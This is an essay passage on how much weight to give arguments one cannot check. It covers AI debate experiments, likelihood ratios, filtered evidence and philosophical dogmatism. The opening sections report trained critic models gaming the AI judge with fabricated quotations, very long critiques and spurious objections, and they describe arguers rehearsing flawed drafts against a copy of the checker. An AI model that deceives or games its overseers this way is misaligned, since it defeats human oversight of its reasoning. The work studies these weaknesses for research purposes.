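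The extra turn did not make the arguments more honest. When the judge was handicapped, the critic often made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the arguer had misread the question, and the arguer replied in capital letters with its own accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it could read all three turns. Kenton and colleagues call the result only a "tentative positive update" in favour of extra turns.

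### Critics who learn to fool the judge

A critic can exploit the judge as well. In their first attempts, Kenton and colleagues put no limit on the length of a critique. The critiques grew longer, and the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers, so the false-alarm rate must have been very high. They solved this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. They think some such restriction is probably necessary, but admit that it may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

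According to their account, Lennie Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a smaller model. Their arguer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that this model had almost mastered its problems before training began, and suspect this is why Wells and colleagues artificially restricted its reasoning. That may explain why debate protected the judge in one experiment but not the other, though the models, problems and training also differed.

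Even a critic that knows the right answer may not be able to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic separately, this time using the answer key. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic for the critic to learn from or too hard to change.

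Requiring the arguer to write in short, numbered steps, which should be easier to check one at a time, did not help either. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than before. Barkallah and colleagues did succeed in checking proofs block by block, but in their method a model rewrote the proof after its author had finished it, so the author was not learning to exploit the format.

### Why these results may not cover obfuscated arguments

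None of these studies reports a test with obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues write that the problem "does not directly apply" to their experiment, because the theory assumes a particular structure and limits on computing power that do not fit their debates. But the problem can arise whenever an argument has a flaw that the critic can't find. The critic would then probably have no advantage over the judge, which is when debate failed in their experiment.

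The tasks also made it hard to hide a flaw. A wrong program fails on some input, and a wrong solution to a puzzle has at least one wrong cell, so a single example can expose either. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, a judge who distrusted the argument could ignore it and solve the problem alone, with about a two in three chance of success. A person judging a long argument that a new reactor design is safe usually can't expose a flaw with a single example or work out the answer without the argument.

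The miss rates in these experiments therefore apply mainly to flaws that a capable critic can find, and in some of them the critic also had to explain the flaw in about 100 words. Even the 2% in the test with five copies of GPT-5.2 doesn't show how often judges would miss a faulty step that neither side can identify. Barnes and Christiano constructed arguments with such steps but did not measure how often judges went wrong. Measuring this would require showing judges obfuscated arguments mixed with correct ones of the same length and form, and reporting both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

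The trained critics' behaviour suggests that judges would find this test hard. Early in training, Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded that a solution was right, but late in training it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. A critic that objects to nearly every argument and cannot say where the mistake is gives the judge almost no help.

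## How much evidence it is that you found no flaw

When a checker without a useful critic looks for a mistake in an argument and finds none, they should become more confident that the argument is correct. How much more confident depends on how often they would also find nothing in a flawed argument.

Greenberg and Travis M., in *How to sort evidence from B.S*, recommend asking how many times more likely an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. This number is the *likelihood ratio*. When the observation is "I looked and found no flaw", the ratio is the checker's chance of finding nothing in a correct argument, divided by the chance of finding nothing in a flawed one:

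likelihood ratio = (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ miss rate

By Bayes' rule, the checker multiplies the odds that the argument is correct by this ratio. Suppose the checker initially gives the argument a 20% chance of being correct, or odds of 1 to 4. If the ratio is 6, the odds become 6 to 4, or 60%. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so finding no flaw is no evidence that the argument is correct.

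The top of the fraction can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than 1 divided by the miss rate. For a checker who misses half of all flaws, the ratio is at most 2, even if they never reject a correct argument.

### A measured ratio

*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026), a study of how to recognise AI-written mathematics, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could judge the correctness of proofs for the study. The test used 17 proofs from papers withdrawn from a machine-learning conference after reviewers pointed out a flaw, and 13 control proofs that reviewers had described as correct. The model was told that every published proof has some defect, and was asked to find the worst one and rate its seriousness from 0 to 10. A score of 5 or more meant that the proof needed a new argument, not just an extra line.

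The model gave such a score to 12 of the 17 flawed proofs and 2 of the 13 controls. If we count these scores as rejections, it passed 5 of the 17 flawed proofs (29%) and 11 of the 13 correct ones (85%), so a correct proof was about 2.9 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. A checker who thought a proof had a 50% chance of being correct should raise this to 74% after a pass.

The same pass raises the chance of correctness much less for an argument that was unlikely to be correct. Suppose strangers send in 1,000 proofs of famous open problems and ten are correct. The model would pass about eight of the ten correct proofs and about 291 of the 990 flawed ones. A proof that passes therefore has about a 3% chance of being correct, up from 1%. For a pass to raise that chance from 1% to 50%, the checker would have to pass correct proofs at 99 times the rate of flawed ones, so it could miss the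 flaws in at most about 1% of flawed proofs.

With only 30 proofs, the ratio of 2.9 is very uncertain. By the usual approximate calculation, the data are compatible with ratios from about 1.3 to 6, so a pass might raise a 50% probability that a proof is correct to anywhere from 57% to 86%. The labels also come from reviewers' comments, and the reviewers may have overlooked flaws in some of the controls. However, 2.9 isn't unusual, since a single copy of GPT-5.2 had the same ratio in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The group of five copies had a ratio of about 29, which would raise a probability of 1% to 23%.

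A checker's confidence that there is no flaw may add no further evidence. Huang and colleagues told their model not to report its confidence because they had measured it on the same task and found that it carried no information.

### Arguers who rehearse

The ratio of 2.9 applies when the checker sees whatever argument the arguer happened to write. But the arguer may test several flawed drafts on a copy of the checker and submit one that passes, much as in the last section's example with 20 wrong answers.

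If each draft independently has a 29% chance of passing, an arguer with ten drafts has a 97% chance of finding one that passes. The table shows how the ratio falls as the number of drafts grows.

| Drafts tested | Chance that a flawed draft passes | Ratio if honest arguers rehearse too | Ratio if honest arguers submit their only draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
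| 5 | 82% | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 97% | 1.03 | 0.87 |

If honest arguers also test ten drafts, they will almost always find one that passes, so the ratio is 1 divided by 0.97, or about 1.03. A pass then moves the checker from 50% to 51%. If honest arguers don't test drafts first, the checker rejects 15% of them and only 3% of the dishonest ones. Dishonest arguers then pass slightly more often, so a pass should move the checker from 50% down to 47%.

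Checkers can also give an arguer this practice without meaning to. When Christiano cannot understand a program, his policy is to send it back and ask for another. If a checker also sends back every argument in which they find a flaw, and accepts the first in which they find none, the arguer gets to practise on the checker directly.

These figures hold only if the drafts are independent, and often they aren't. If the ten drafts are ten wordings of one bad argument, a checker who sees the flaw in one will probably see it in all. In the extreme case, the chance that a flawed draft passes stays at 29% and the ratio stays at 2.9.

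In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small language model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten tries would have solved 96% of them. Given how often it solved each problem, the expected figure was 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128. Perhaps false claims differ in the same way, and for some of them nearly every argument contains an obvious mistake. If ten drafts fooled the checker 61% of the time instead of 97%, the ratio would be about 1.6 with honest arguers who rehearse.

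An arguer may also need fewer drafts if the checker's objections show which weaknesses to repair.

### What the number of attempts tells a checker

The table also assumes that an arguer with a false claim has only flawed drafts. Suppose instead that every draft has a 50% chance of being correct, and that the arguer submits the first one to pass. That draft is correct 74% of the time, whether the arguer needed one attempt or ten. More attempts only make it more likely that some draft passes. Iyengar derives the general formula.

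In practice, a checker rarely knows how often an arguer's drafts are correct, but many failed attempts suggest that few are. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one, and had human experts check a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight.

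This can happen even if the verifier has not become worse. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones, so that it is always 10 times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one. If half of the model's solutions to a problem are correct, only 9% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 5% are correct, 66% of the accepted ones are wrong. A checker who learns that an arguer needed eight attempts should therefore start from a lower probability that the argument is correct, as well as worrying about the ratio.

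Rao and colleagues also asked two AI models to judge the accepted solutions. For problems that had taken five to eight attempts, the models judged 24% and 13% of the solutions wrong, while human experts found 49% wrong. Using a similar checker to estimate a checker's miss rate may therefore give a figure that is much too low.

Whether a checker should act on an argument that passes depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a developer who keeps generating solutions until an imperfect verifier accepts one. Correct solutions tend to appear early, so the longer the search goes on, the more likely it is that the accepted solution is wrong. If accepting a wrong solution does ten times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the developer in this model does best by generating no solutions at all. With the same ratio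 of harm to benefit, a checker should act on an argument only if it has at least a 91% chance of being correct. A pass with a likelihood ratio of 2.9 raises a 50% chance only to 74%.

### Getting the weight back

A checker who wants to know how much it means to find no flaw can start by measuring their own miss rate. Someone else plants errors in some of a set of correct arguments, and the checker tries to identify which ones were changed. A checker who catches 20 out of 20 planted errors could still have a miss rate of 14%, because a checker with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted errors without a miss.

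The person who plants the errors should also be as capable as the arguer, which is hard to arrange when the arguer is the strongest reasoner available. Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that tests for computer programs accept a larger share of wrong programs when a more capable model wrote the programs. A record built on weaker arguers' mistakes will overstate the checker's ability.

A check that the arguer could not foresee can defeat rehearsal. Suppose the arguer has tested ten drafts against the usual checker, so that a pass from that checker has a ratio of only 1.03. If the checker then gives the argument to a second reader, whom the arguer did not know about and who has different weaknesses, a pass from that reader has the full ratio of 2.9. This works only once, because after the arguer learns the verdict, it can rehearse against the second reader too.

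Adding more readers of the same kind is less useful and can do harm. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Suppose that each judge accepts a correct argument 90% of the time and a certain kind of flawed one 60% of the time. One judge's approval is then 1.5 times as likely for a correct argument as for a flawed one. A majority vote of 101 such judges would accept almost every correct argument and about 98% of the flawed ones, so its approval is only 1.02 times as likely for a correct argument. Iyengar gives the exact condition under which adding judges weakens the evidence in this way. Real AI judges met that condition on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions.

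The vote is useless in this example because it discards the count. About 91 judges would approve a correct argument and about 61 a flawed one, so a checker who saw the count could easily tell the two arguments apart.

The evidence can be much stronger if an able opponent has also looked and found nothing. If the opponent would find 90% of the flaws that the checker misses, and never objects to a correct argument, the opponent's silence has a ratio of 10. Multiplied by the checker's own 2.9, this gives 29. But suppose that half of the flawed arguments that get past the checker are obfuscated, so that no opponent can say where the flaw is. The opponent then misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 55%, and the ratio for silence falls to 1.8. Silence also has a ratio close to 1 if the opponent looked at the argument for only ten minutes or would rather not offend its author.

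### Arguments that somebody chose for you

Rehearsal is one case of *filtered evidence*, which is evidence that somebody selected because it supports a conclusion. In his essay *The Bottom Line*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer works for whichever owner pays more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes "and therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the page with every true sign that favours box B. He chose the conclusion before he looked at any of the signs, so his conclusion is evidence only about who paid him.

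But the signs are real, and it is hard to see how a listener can ignore them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, answers with a simpler example. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He points out that the listener's conclusion could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. The arithmetic for three kinds of speaker shows how wide the range is:

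- If the speaker decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds. The ratio is 8, and the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%.
- If the speaker reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three, the ratio is about 1.4 and the chance is 59%.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails. The ratio is 1/16 and the chance is 6%.

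A listener has to consider the fact that this speaker said these words, as well as the words themselves. A checker who finds no flaw has to do the same, because an arguer who tests drafts in advance presents only those in which the checker would find nothing wrong.

Even good arguments can count against a conclusion if they are weaker than we would expect were it true. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a page of notes by Gwern, includes a calculation by a correspondent called nshepperd. The quality of arguments for a claim averages 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 either way. An advocate who has ten arguments presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are above both averages, and if the advocate had picked them at random, they would favour the claim by a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. But they are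 the best of ten, and the best of ten would probably score higher if the claim were true, so they count against it.

However, the listener also knows that the other six arguments all scored below 1.07. Each score that low is only 0.74 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying 2.3 by 0.74 six times gives a ratio of about 0.40, so the presentation is evidence against the claim. If the advocate had chosen the same four arguments from only six, two would be missing and the ratio would be 1.29, which favours the claim.

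In the comments under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says a listener's probability that box B contains the diamond should start at 50% and rise with every point the arguer makes, since each one rules out the possibility that he had nothing more to offer. It should drop suddenly when he says "therefore", because the listener then knows there are no more points. Another commenter added that if the evidence strongly favoured box B, a clever arguer would find a way to sum it up, so a long series of small points is itself a bad sign.

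An argument's length matters for a similar reason. Suppose that for some kind of claim, 20% of honest arguers can give a one-page proof, but only 4% of arguers with a false claim can fit a convincing flawed proof on one page. A short argument that passes then has a likelihood ratio of 5 from its length alone. A long one has a ratio of 80 divided by 96, or 0.83, which is a small penalty. If 90% of honest arguers had a one-page proof, a long argument would have a ratio of about 0.1. Length should therefore worry a checker mainly when the claim, if true, ought to have a short proof. The Riemann hypothesis was never that kind of claim, and in any case the kernels that checked Alpöge's 17 million lines hardly ever miss a faulty step, so the argument's length did not count against it.

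Yudkowsky thinks an opponent is a good remedy for filtered evidence. Courts rely on the theory that they will see everything if each side has a motive to present whatever helps it. He considers two opposed arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but much worse when a problem has many sides. He also warns against dismissing any unwelcome argument as filtered. People who know a dispute well have usually heard the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to imagine unseen evidence that would cancel out a point they dislike.

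### When every argument sounds right

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* gives the best-known account of a checker whose likelihood ratio is 1, so that finding no flaw in an argument is no evidence that it is sound. He recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, a book of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and finding it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he could not believe he had been fooled. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all, and he went back and forth for several more rounds.

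He escaped by reading other pseudohistorians, who variously attributed Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and tsunamis from a meteor strike. Each explanation seemed practically proven, but they could not all be true. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

This was, in effect, a test of his miss rate without planted errors. At most one of several incompatible theories can be right, and he found them all convincing, so he must have missed the flaws in the rest. He also found the mainstream case convincing whenever he read it. His chance of being convinced was therefore close to 100% whether the argument was correct or flawed, and the ratio of the two chances was about 1. Alexander says that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, convincingness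 is no evidence, and he should keep the belief he started with. He applies this only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. But he thinks most people would be right to apply it much more widely, because clever people could talk them into anything.

*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) replies that a convincing argument is hard to make, and harder for a false claim than for a true one. For many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources would fail to make one. A convincing argument therefore has a likelihood ratio a little above 1, and anyone who can easily be convinced of falsehoods is "convinced by the wrong things". A commenter on the original version of Alexander's *Epistemic learned helplessness* similarly objected that a ratio of 1 only reflects the reader's ignorance of the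 subject, which the reader can cure by learning to tell good arguments from bad ones.

Both objections hold for most readers and most arguers. Very few checkers have a ratio of exactly 1, and Alexander would presumably notice if a book on ancient history contradicted itself on every page. But the reply depends on the arguer having only "ordinary resources". In the rehearsal table, the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.03 as the arguer goes from one draft to ten, and a much more capable arguer can write many more than ten. A ratio of 1.03 is some evidence, but too little to change anyone's decision. The ratio can also fall below 1, a case the reply omits. Learning the subject does help, although a checker may need years to catch up with an arguer who already knows it.

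Alexander goes further than his own reasoning allows when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an arguer is right. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the starting probability unchanged, so if he thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance historians had the Early Bronze Age badly wrong, he should still think so after hearing an argument he cannot assess.

Another commenter on the original essay pointed out that people known to be persuadable attract dishonest arguers. This makes the arguments that reach them worse on average, so they should also start from a lower probability than other people that an argument is sound.

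Alexander admits that his policy has a drawback. If nobody could be moved by arguments, nobody would ever find out that something basic and widely believed was wrong, and he is glad that some people are more willing to listen. A checker with a ratio of 1 can still use the judgment of someone with a higher ratio. If a historian accepts 80% of correct arguments in her field and 5% of flawed ones, her approval has a ratio of 16. The checker then has to find out her record, which may be easier than learning enough Near Eastern history to judge the argument.

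## Keeping a belief against an argument you cannot answer

People who lose an argument often keep their original belief, even when they cannot say what was wrong with the argument. Alexander thought this was right for arguments he could not assess, though it can look like stubbornness. Probability theory supports him if the argument would be equally likely to seem convincing whether its conclusion were true or false, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. Philosophers have asked the harder question of whether you can still *know* something after meeting an argument against it that you cannot answer.

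### Silenced but not persuaded

In Plato's *Republic* (in *The Complete Plato*), Socrates argues that cities will be well governed only if philosophers rule them. Adeimantus replies that nobody can answer Socrates, but that his listeners feel he has led them "astray a little at each step" because they are less practised at question and answer. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts players whom a better player slowly hems in until they have no piece to move. Although they have run out of things to say, he says, they are still right, because anyone can see that most people who spend their lives on philosophy turn out strange and that even the best of them are useless to their cities.

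Slight doubts about the steps of an argument add up over many steps, as they do in a long proof. A reader can therefore accept each step and still consistently doubt the conclusion.

Socrates agrees that good philosophers are useless to their cities, but he blames the cities, which he compares to a ship whose sailors ignore the one man aboard who can navigate. The listeners were right that philosophers are useless, but this didn't contradict the conclusion they were resisting. Someone who cannot answer an argument may therefore hold a true belief and still be wrong to think that it refutes the argument.

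Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century, drew a more radical lesson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), sceptics of his school were skilled at matching any argument with an equally strong one on the other side, which led them to suspend judgement. In his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus explains what to do when nobody has thought of an opposing argument. He tells his opponent that the theory of the opponent's school was already sound before its founder was born, though nobody had noticed it. In the same way, an equally good argument against the theory may already exist unnoticed, so Sextus will not yet accept the theory.

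This reply works against every argument, including good ones, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. It also counts against the listener's existing beliefs, because someone may one day find an unanswerable argument against those too. Sextus accepted this consequence, but most people who want to resist a clever argument do not.

Bertrand Russell's experience with the ontological argument is closer to the ordinary case. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is the greatest being anyone can conceive, that a being that exists is greater than one that is only imagined, and that God must therefore exist. Russell recalled that in 1894, on his way back from buying a tin of tobacco, he threw the tin in the air and exclaimed that the argument was sound. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), he wrote that it is easier to feel sure that the argument is fallacious than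 to find exactly where the fallacy lies.

In Anselm's lifetime, a monk called Gaunilo gave a reason to doubt Anselm's argument for God's existence without finding the fallacy in it. He pointed out that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. If the two arguments really have the same form, and there is no such island, something is wrong with both. Anselm replied that the reasoning applies only to God, so Gaunilo's objection depends on whether the two arguments are alike in the ways that matter.

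### The dogmatism paradox

A puzzle by the American philosopher Saul Kripke, published by Gilbert Harman in 1973, seems to show that once you know something, you may disregard everything anyone says against it. Suppose you know that Tom stole a library book. Evidence against a truth is misleading, so you know that any evidence of Tom's innocence is misleading. You should disregard evidence that you know to be misleading, so it seems you may disregard any evidence that Tom is innocent.

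Harman replied that new evidence can change what you know. If you know today that Tom is guilty, you know that any evidence of his innocence would be misleading. But once you get such evidence, you may no longer know that he is guilty, and so may no longer know that the evidence is misleading.

Suppose, for example, that you are 98% sure Tom is guilty. The library has sent an envelope that may contain a record placing him in another city that day. The chance that it does is 2% if he is guilty and 20% if he is innocent. Before you open the envelope, there is only a 0.4% chance that it contains such a record and Tom is innocent. In that sense, you know that if the record is there, it is misleading. But if you open the envelope and find the record, your confidence that Tom is guilty, and therefore that the record is misleading, should fall to 83%. You were sure of the "if" sentence mainly because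 you didn't expect to find a record.

Leaving the envelope sealed would do little to protect your knowledge, though Harman's reply still seems to allow it. Opening the envelope has a 2.4% chance of lowering your confidence to 83% and a 97.6% chance of raising it to 98.4%. These average out at 98%, so you should not expect to end up less confident. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who will interpret free evidence correctly can never expect to make worse decisions by looking at it.

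Good's result does not apply to people who would misinterpret the evidence. Someone who knows that skilled talkers usually persuade them more than the arguments justify may decide better by not listening. This reason for avoiding certain arguers depends on the listener's weakness, not on already knowing the answer.

### Fantl's argument

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a more careful dogmatism in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. He calls an argument *apparently flawless* to you if you have spent a reasonable time on it, find every step compelling, and have at most a vague hunch about where it goes wrong. In his sense, you are open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to become less confident in your belief when you find the argument apparently flawless. He argues that you can sometimes refuse to become less confident and still know that your belief is true.

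This is easy to accept when you have evidence that other people lack. If you committed a murder and the police find somebody else's fingerprints on the weapon, you still know that you did it, even if you cannot explain the fingerprints. Fantl is interested in harder cases, in which many people would find the opposing argument convincing even if they had all your evidence. His argument has four steps:

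1. For any controversial claim that you know as a layperson, there could easily be an apparently flawless argument against it. Clever people want to refute the claim, and some of them will use methods that you cannot assess.
2. You can know something even though such an argument could easily exist. Otherwise, people who cannot answer Zeno's arguments against motion would not know that things move.
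3. If you know something even though you should expect such arguments, then actually meeting one will sometimes make too little difference to destroy your knowledge.
4. Laypeople do know some controversial claims, such as that the Holocaust happened or that vaccines do not cause autism.

It follows that laypeople sometimes know a controversial claim even after meeting an argument against it that they cannot fault.

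Sextus also thought that an unanswerable argument might turn up against almost any belief, and he concluded that we should suspend judgement. Fantl argues instead that if such arguments are to be expected whether or not a belief is true, meeting one is little evidence against it.

The third step needs the most defence. Fantl illustrates it with a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which Sam sees his home in ruins in a magic mirror and wants to go back at once. Galadriel reminds him that he already knew evil things might be happening there when he chose to go on. Fantl accepts that learning something has happened sometimes matters in a way that knowing it might happen does not. People who only just know something may lose their knowledge when they meet a good argument against it. He claims only that well-supported knowledge can often survive such an argument.

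He also quotes another philosopher, Tom Kelly, who says that if you cannot find a flaw in an argument, either it has none or you are unable to see it. When your own limitations are the better explanation, Kelly thinks you should keep your belief. Kelly calls this an unusually modest sort of dogmatism because it rests on doubts about your own ability.

### How an amateur can keep what an expert loses

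Fantl also argues that lacking expertise can help people keep what they know. Suppose a layperson and a climate scientist are each 98% sure that human activity is warming the planet. Both read a sophisticated statistical argument that it is not, and neither can find a flaw. The scientist would fail to find one 90% of the time if the argument were correct, but only 5% of the time if it were misleading. Her failure is therefore 18 times as likely if the argument is correct, so her confidence should fall to 73%. The layperson would fail 90% of the time if the argument were correct and 80% of the time if it were misleading, so his confidence should fall only to 97.8%.

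One objection is that the layperson should be just as suspicious of the arguments on his own side. Fantl answers that the two sides may rest on different kinds of evidence. The layperson cannot assess climate statistics, but he can learn from people who know, and he believes in global warming because scientists agree about it. Fantl's test is whether a kind of evidence would be enough by itself to give you knowledge, as scientific testimony normally would and a calculation you cannot follow would not.

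This protection disappears when the belief and the argument rest on the same kind of evidence. In one of his examples, you believe that no mammal has 37 legs because nobody has ever seen one that does. If you then see one, you cannot dismiss the sighting as the kind of evidence you are bad at judging, because your belief also rests on what people have seen.

Another case shows that being an amateur is not enough to justify keeping a belief against contrary evidence. A surgeon tells you that you have broken a bone in your wrist. Your employer's doctor has the X-ray, with a handwritten note saying that no fracture is visible, and you can't see one either. You know nothing about reading X-rays, but most people would say that you no longer know the bone is broken. Fantl agrees, because you did not expect such evidence to exist. If you had been certain that the company would produce a convincing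 X-ray whatever the state of your wrist, finding one should not have changed your mind. How much the evidence should matter therefore depends on how likely you were to encounter it if you were right.

The principle doesn't cover every argument that people reasonably reject. Most readers of the false proof that 2 equals 1 can follow its school algebra, and they are still right to reject the proof before they find the division by zero. Fantl concedes that his point about amateurs does not explain why. A better explanation is that everybody has far stronger evidence that 2 is not 1 than that they have checked six lines of algebra correctly.

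### Objections to Fantl

Many people think you may dismiss an argument only if you can answer it. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that someone who cannot refute the reasons on the other side has no ground for preferring either opinion. On this view, the layperson should have suspended judgement about the climate even before hearing the statistical argument.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has a less demanding version of this worry. In an example that Fantl discusses, you studied an economic question carefully fifteen years ago. A quick search now finds thousands of newer articles you haven't read, some of which clearly challenge your view. Ballantyne thinks it is usually no longer rational to hold your old opinion unless you have a reason to distrust the new work or conclusive evidence of your own. Fantl accepts this for some beliefs but thinks knowledge survives more often than Ballantyne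 does. Ballantyne seems right about the economics example, because your opinion rests on the same kind of reading that you have stopped doing. By Fantl's own test, you have no separate source of evidence.

Ballantyne has also questioned whether being an amateur is a reason to stay confident. If amateurs had put in the work to become experts and still found the argument flawless, they would have had to change their minds, so he asks why their lack of effort should protect their confidence. Fantl answers that an amateur who still knows the conclusion is false can expect an expert to find the flaw. This is a fair answer as long as nobody knows whether the expert would find it. Once the amateur hears that the climate scientist read the argument and was stumped, he has her evidence as well as his own, and his confidence should fall too. Fantl agrees that amateurs can lose their knowledge in this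 way.

When laypeople are right to ignore an argument they cannot answer, expert agreement often seems to justify them much more than their own incompetence does. Someone who believed in global warming only because it seemed obvious, and had no idea what scientists thought, would be in a much weaker position. Fantl thinks that a feeling of obviousness can itself give knowledge, even to people without expertise, for example about whether an act of cruelty is wrong. Ballantyne doubts that this extends to technical subjects, because nothing in an amateur's experience has trained the feeling to track the truth there. Ballantyne's view is more plausible here, since a feeling about statistics that has never been tested against feedback is likely to be right only by luck.

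Fantl's critics also disagree about how to treat the arguer. He thinks that if you know an argument is misleading, you often should not engage with it. Debating it with an open mind risks replacing knowledge with a false belief. Debating it with a closed mind tends to be ineffective if you admit that your mind is closed, and insincere if you hide it.

McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, accepts the first half of this and rejects the second. She imagines a friend who has lost his job, spent months at home on social media and begun to believe in QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. She would not be open to adopting his belief, but she would talk to him and try to understand what drew him to it. She argues that leaving some things unsaid need not be deceptive, and compares this to talking with an anxious or angry friend, who is often not helped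 by hearing everything you think about their feelings. People also cling to beliefs that are part of their identity, so making them feel secure may do more than presenting facts.

Fantl replies that this is possible but difficult, and takes charm that many people lack. The friend wants somebody to go through his evidence point by point, and he would probably be less willing to talk if he knew that his listener could not be persuaded. Hiding this from him to keep him talking is harder to excuse than ordinary tact. The two philosophers differ mainly about how often a person can manage such a conversation honestly. Neither thinks that a listener who cannot refute the friend's evidence has to believe it.

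### Watching two experts argue

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes the problem laypeople face when experts disagree. A novice has to decide which of two people who claim to be experts to believe, without being able to judge the technical claims either of them makes.

Sextus had already described a similar problem in the *Outlines*, part of which is translated into English in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*. He considers who could settle a question on which philosophers disagree. People will not trust an uneducated judge, and a philosopher is a party to the dispute. Sextus takes this as a reason to suspend judgement.

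Goldman thinks the novice can often do better by looking at how the experts argue, what other experts think, what credentials each has, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before. Past record is especially useful because anybody can later check some claims that only experts could make. A novice cannot tell whether an astronomer has calculated an eclipse correctly, but can look at the sky on the predicted day. Agreement among other experts counts for less if they are repeating one another.

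Goldman distinguishes two ways a novice can learn from what two experts say in a debate. If the novice understands the reasons and sees that they support the conclusion, the argument gives direct grounds for believing it. If the novice doesn't, but notices that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply, this may be a sign that the first expert knows the subject better. This gives the novice indirect grounds, which depend on the assumption that people who know more tend to win debates.

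Socrates' listeners had good reason to doubt that assumption, since he would probably have beaten them whichever side he took. Winning depends on quickness, preparation and practice as well as knowledge, and the loser may have had a good reply that was too technical for the audience. If the expert who is right wins 60% of such exchanges, a novice who starts undecided should be 60% confident in the winner's position after watching one. But if the more practised speaker always wins, and practice is unrelated to being right, the result should not change the novice's confidence.

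### Zeno and the three doors

Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that nothing moves. In one version of his argument, a person crossing a room must first get halfway, then cover half of what remains, and so on without end. Zeno concluded that nobody can cross the room, because nobody can finish infinitely many tasks.

Diogenes the Cynic is said to have answered an argument against motion like Zeno's by getting up and walking. This showed that the argument had a flaw, but not where the flaw was. Aristotle offered a diagnosis in the century after Zeno, but mathematicians had no exact account of infinite sums until the nineteenth century. If a crossing takes ten seconds at a steady speed and each stage covers half the remaining distance, the stages take 5, 2.5, 1.25 seconds and so on. These times add up to ten seconds, so infinitely many stages can take a finite time. Some philosophers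 still doubt that this settles everything Zeno raised, but people were right to go on believing in motion for more than two thousand years without a full answer.

In 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, answered a reader's question about a game show. A contestant chooses one of three doors. Behind one is a car, and behind the others are goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch, because switching wins two times in three.

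She received about 10,000 letters. By her count, 92% of those from the general public said she was wrong, as did 65% of those from universities. Many of the writers had doctorates, some in mathematics. They argued that two doors remained, so each must have a 50% chance.

The argument for switching is short. The contestant's first choice is right one time in three. The host can always show a goat, whatever the contestant chose, so showing one does not change that chance. The car is therefore behind the other closed door two times in three.

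The argument assumes that the host must always open a door with a goat and offer the switch. If he had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, the chance of winning by switching would be 50%. The reader's question did not state the rule outright, but most of the angry letter writers accepted the usual rules and still got the probability wrong. The mathematician Paul Erdős also rejected the answer at first. According to his friend Andrew Vázsonyi, only a computer simulation changed his mind.

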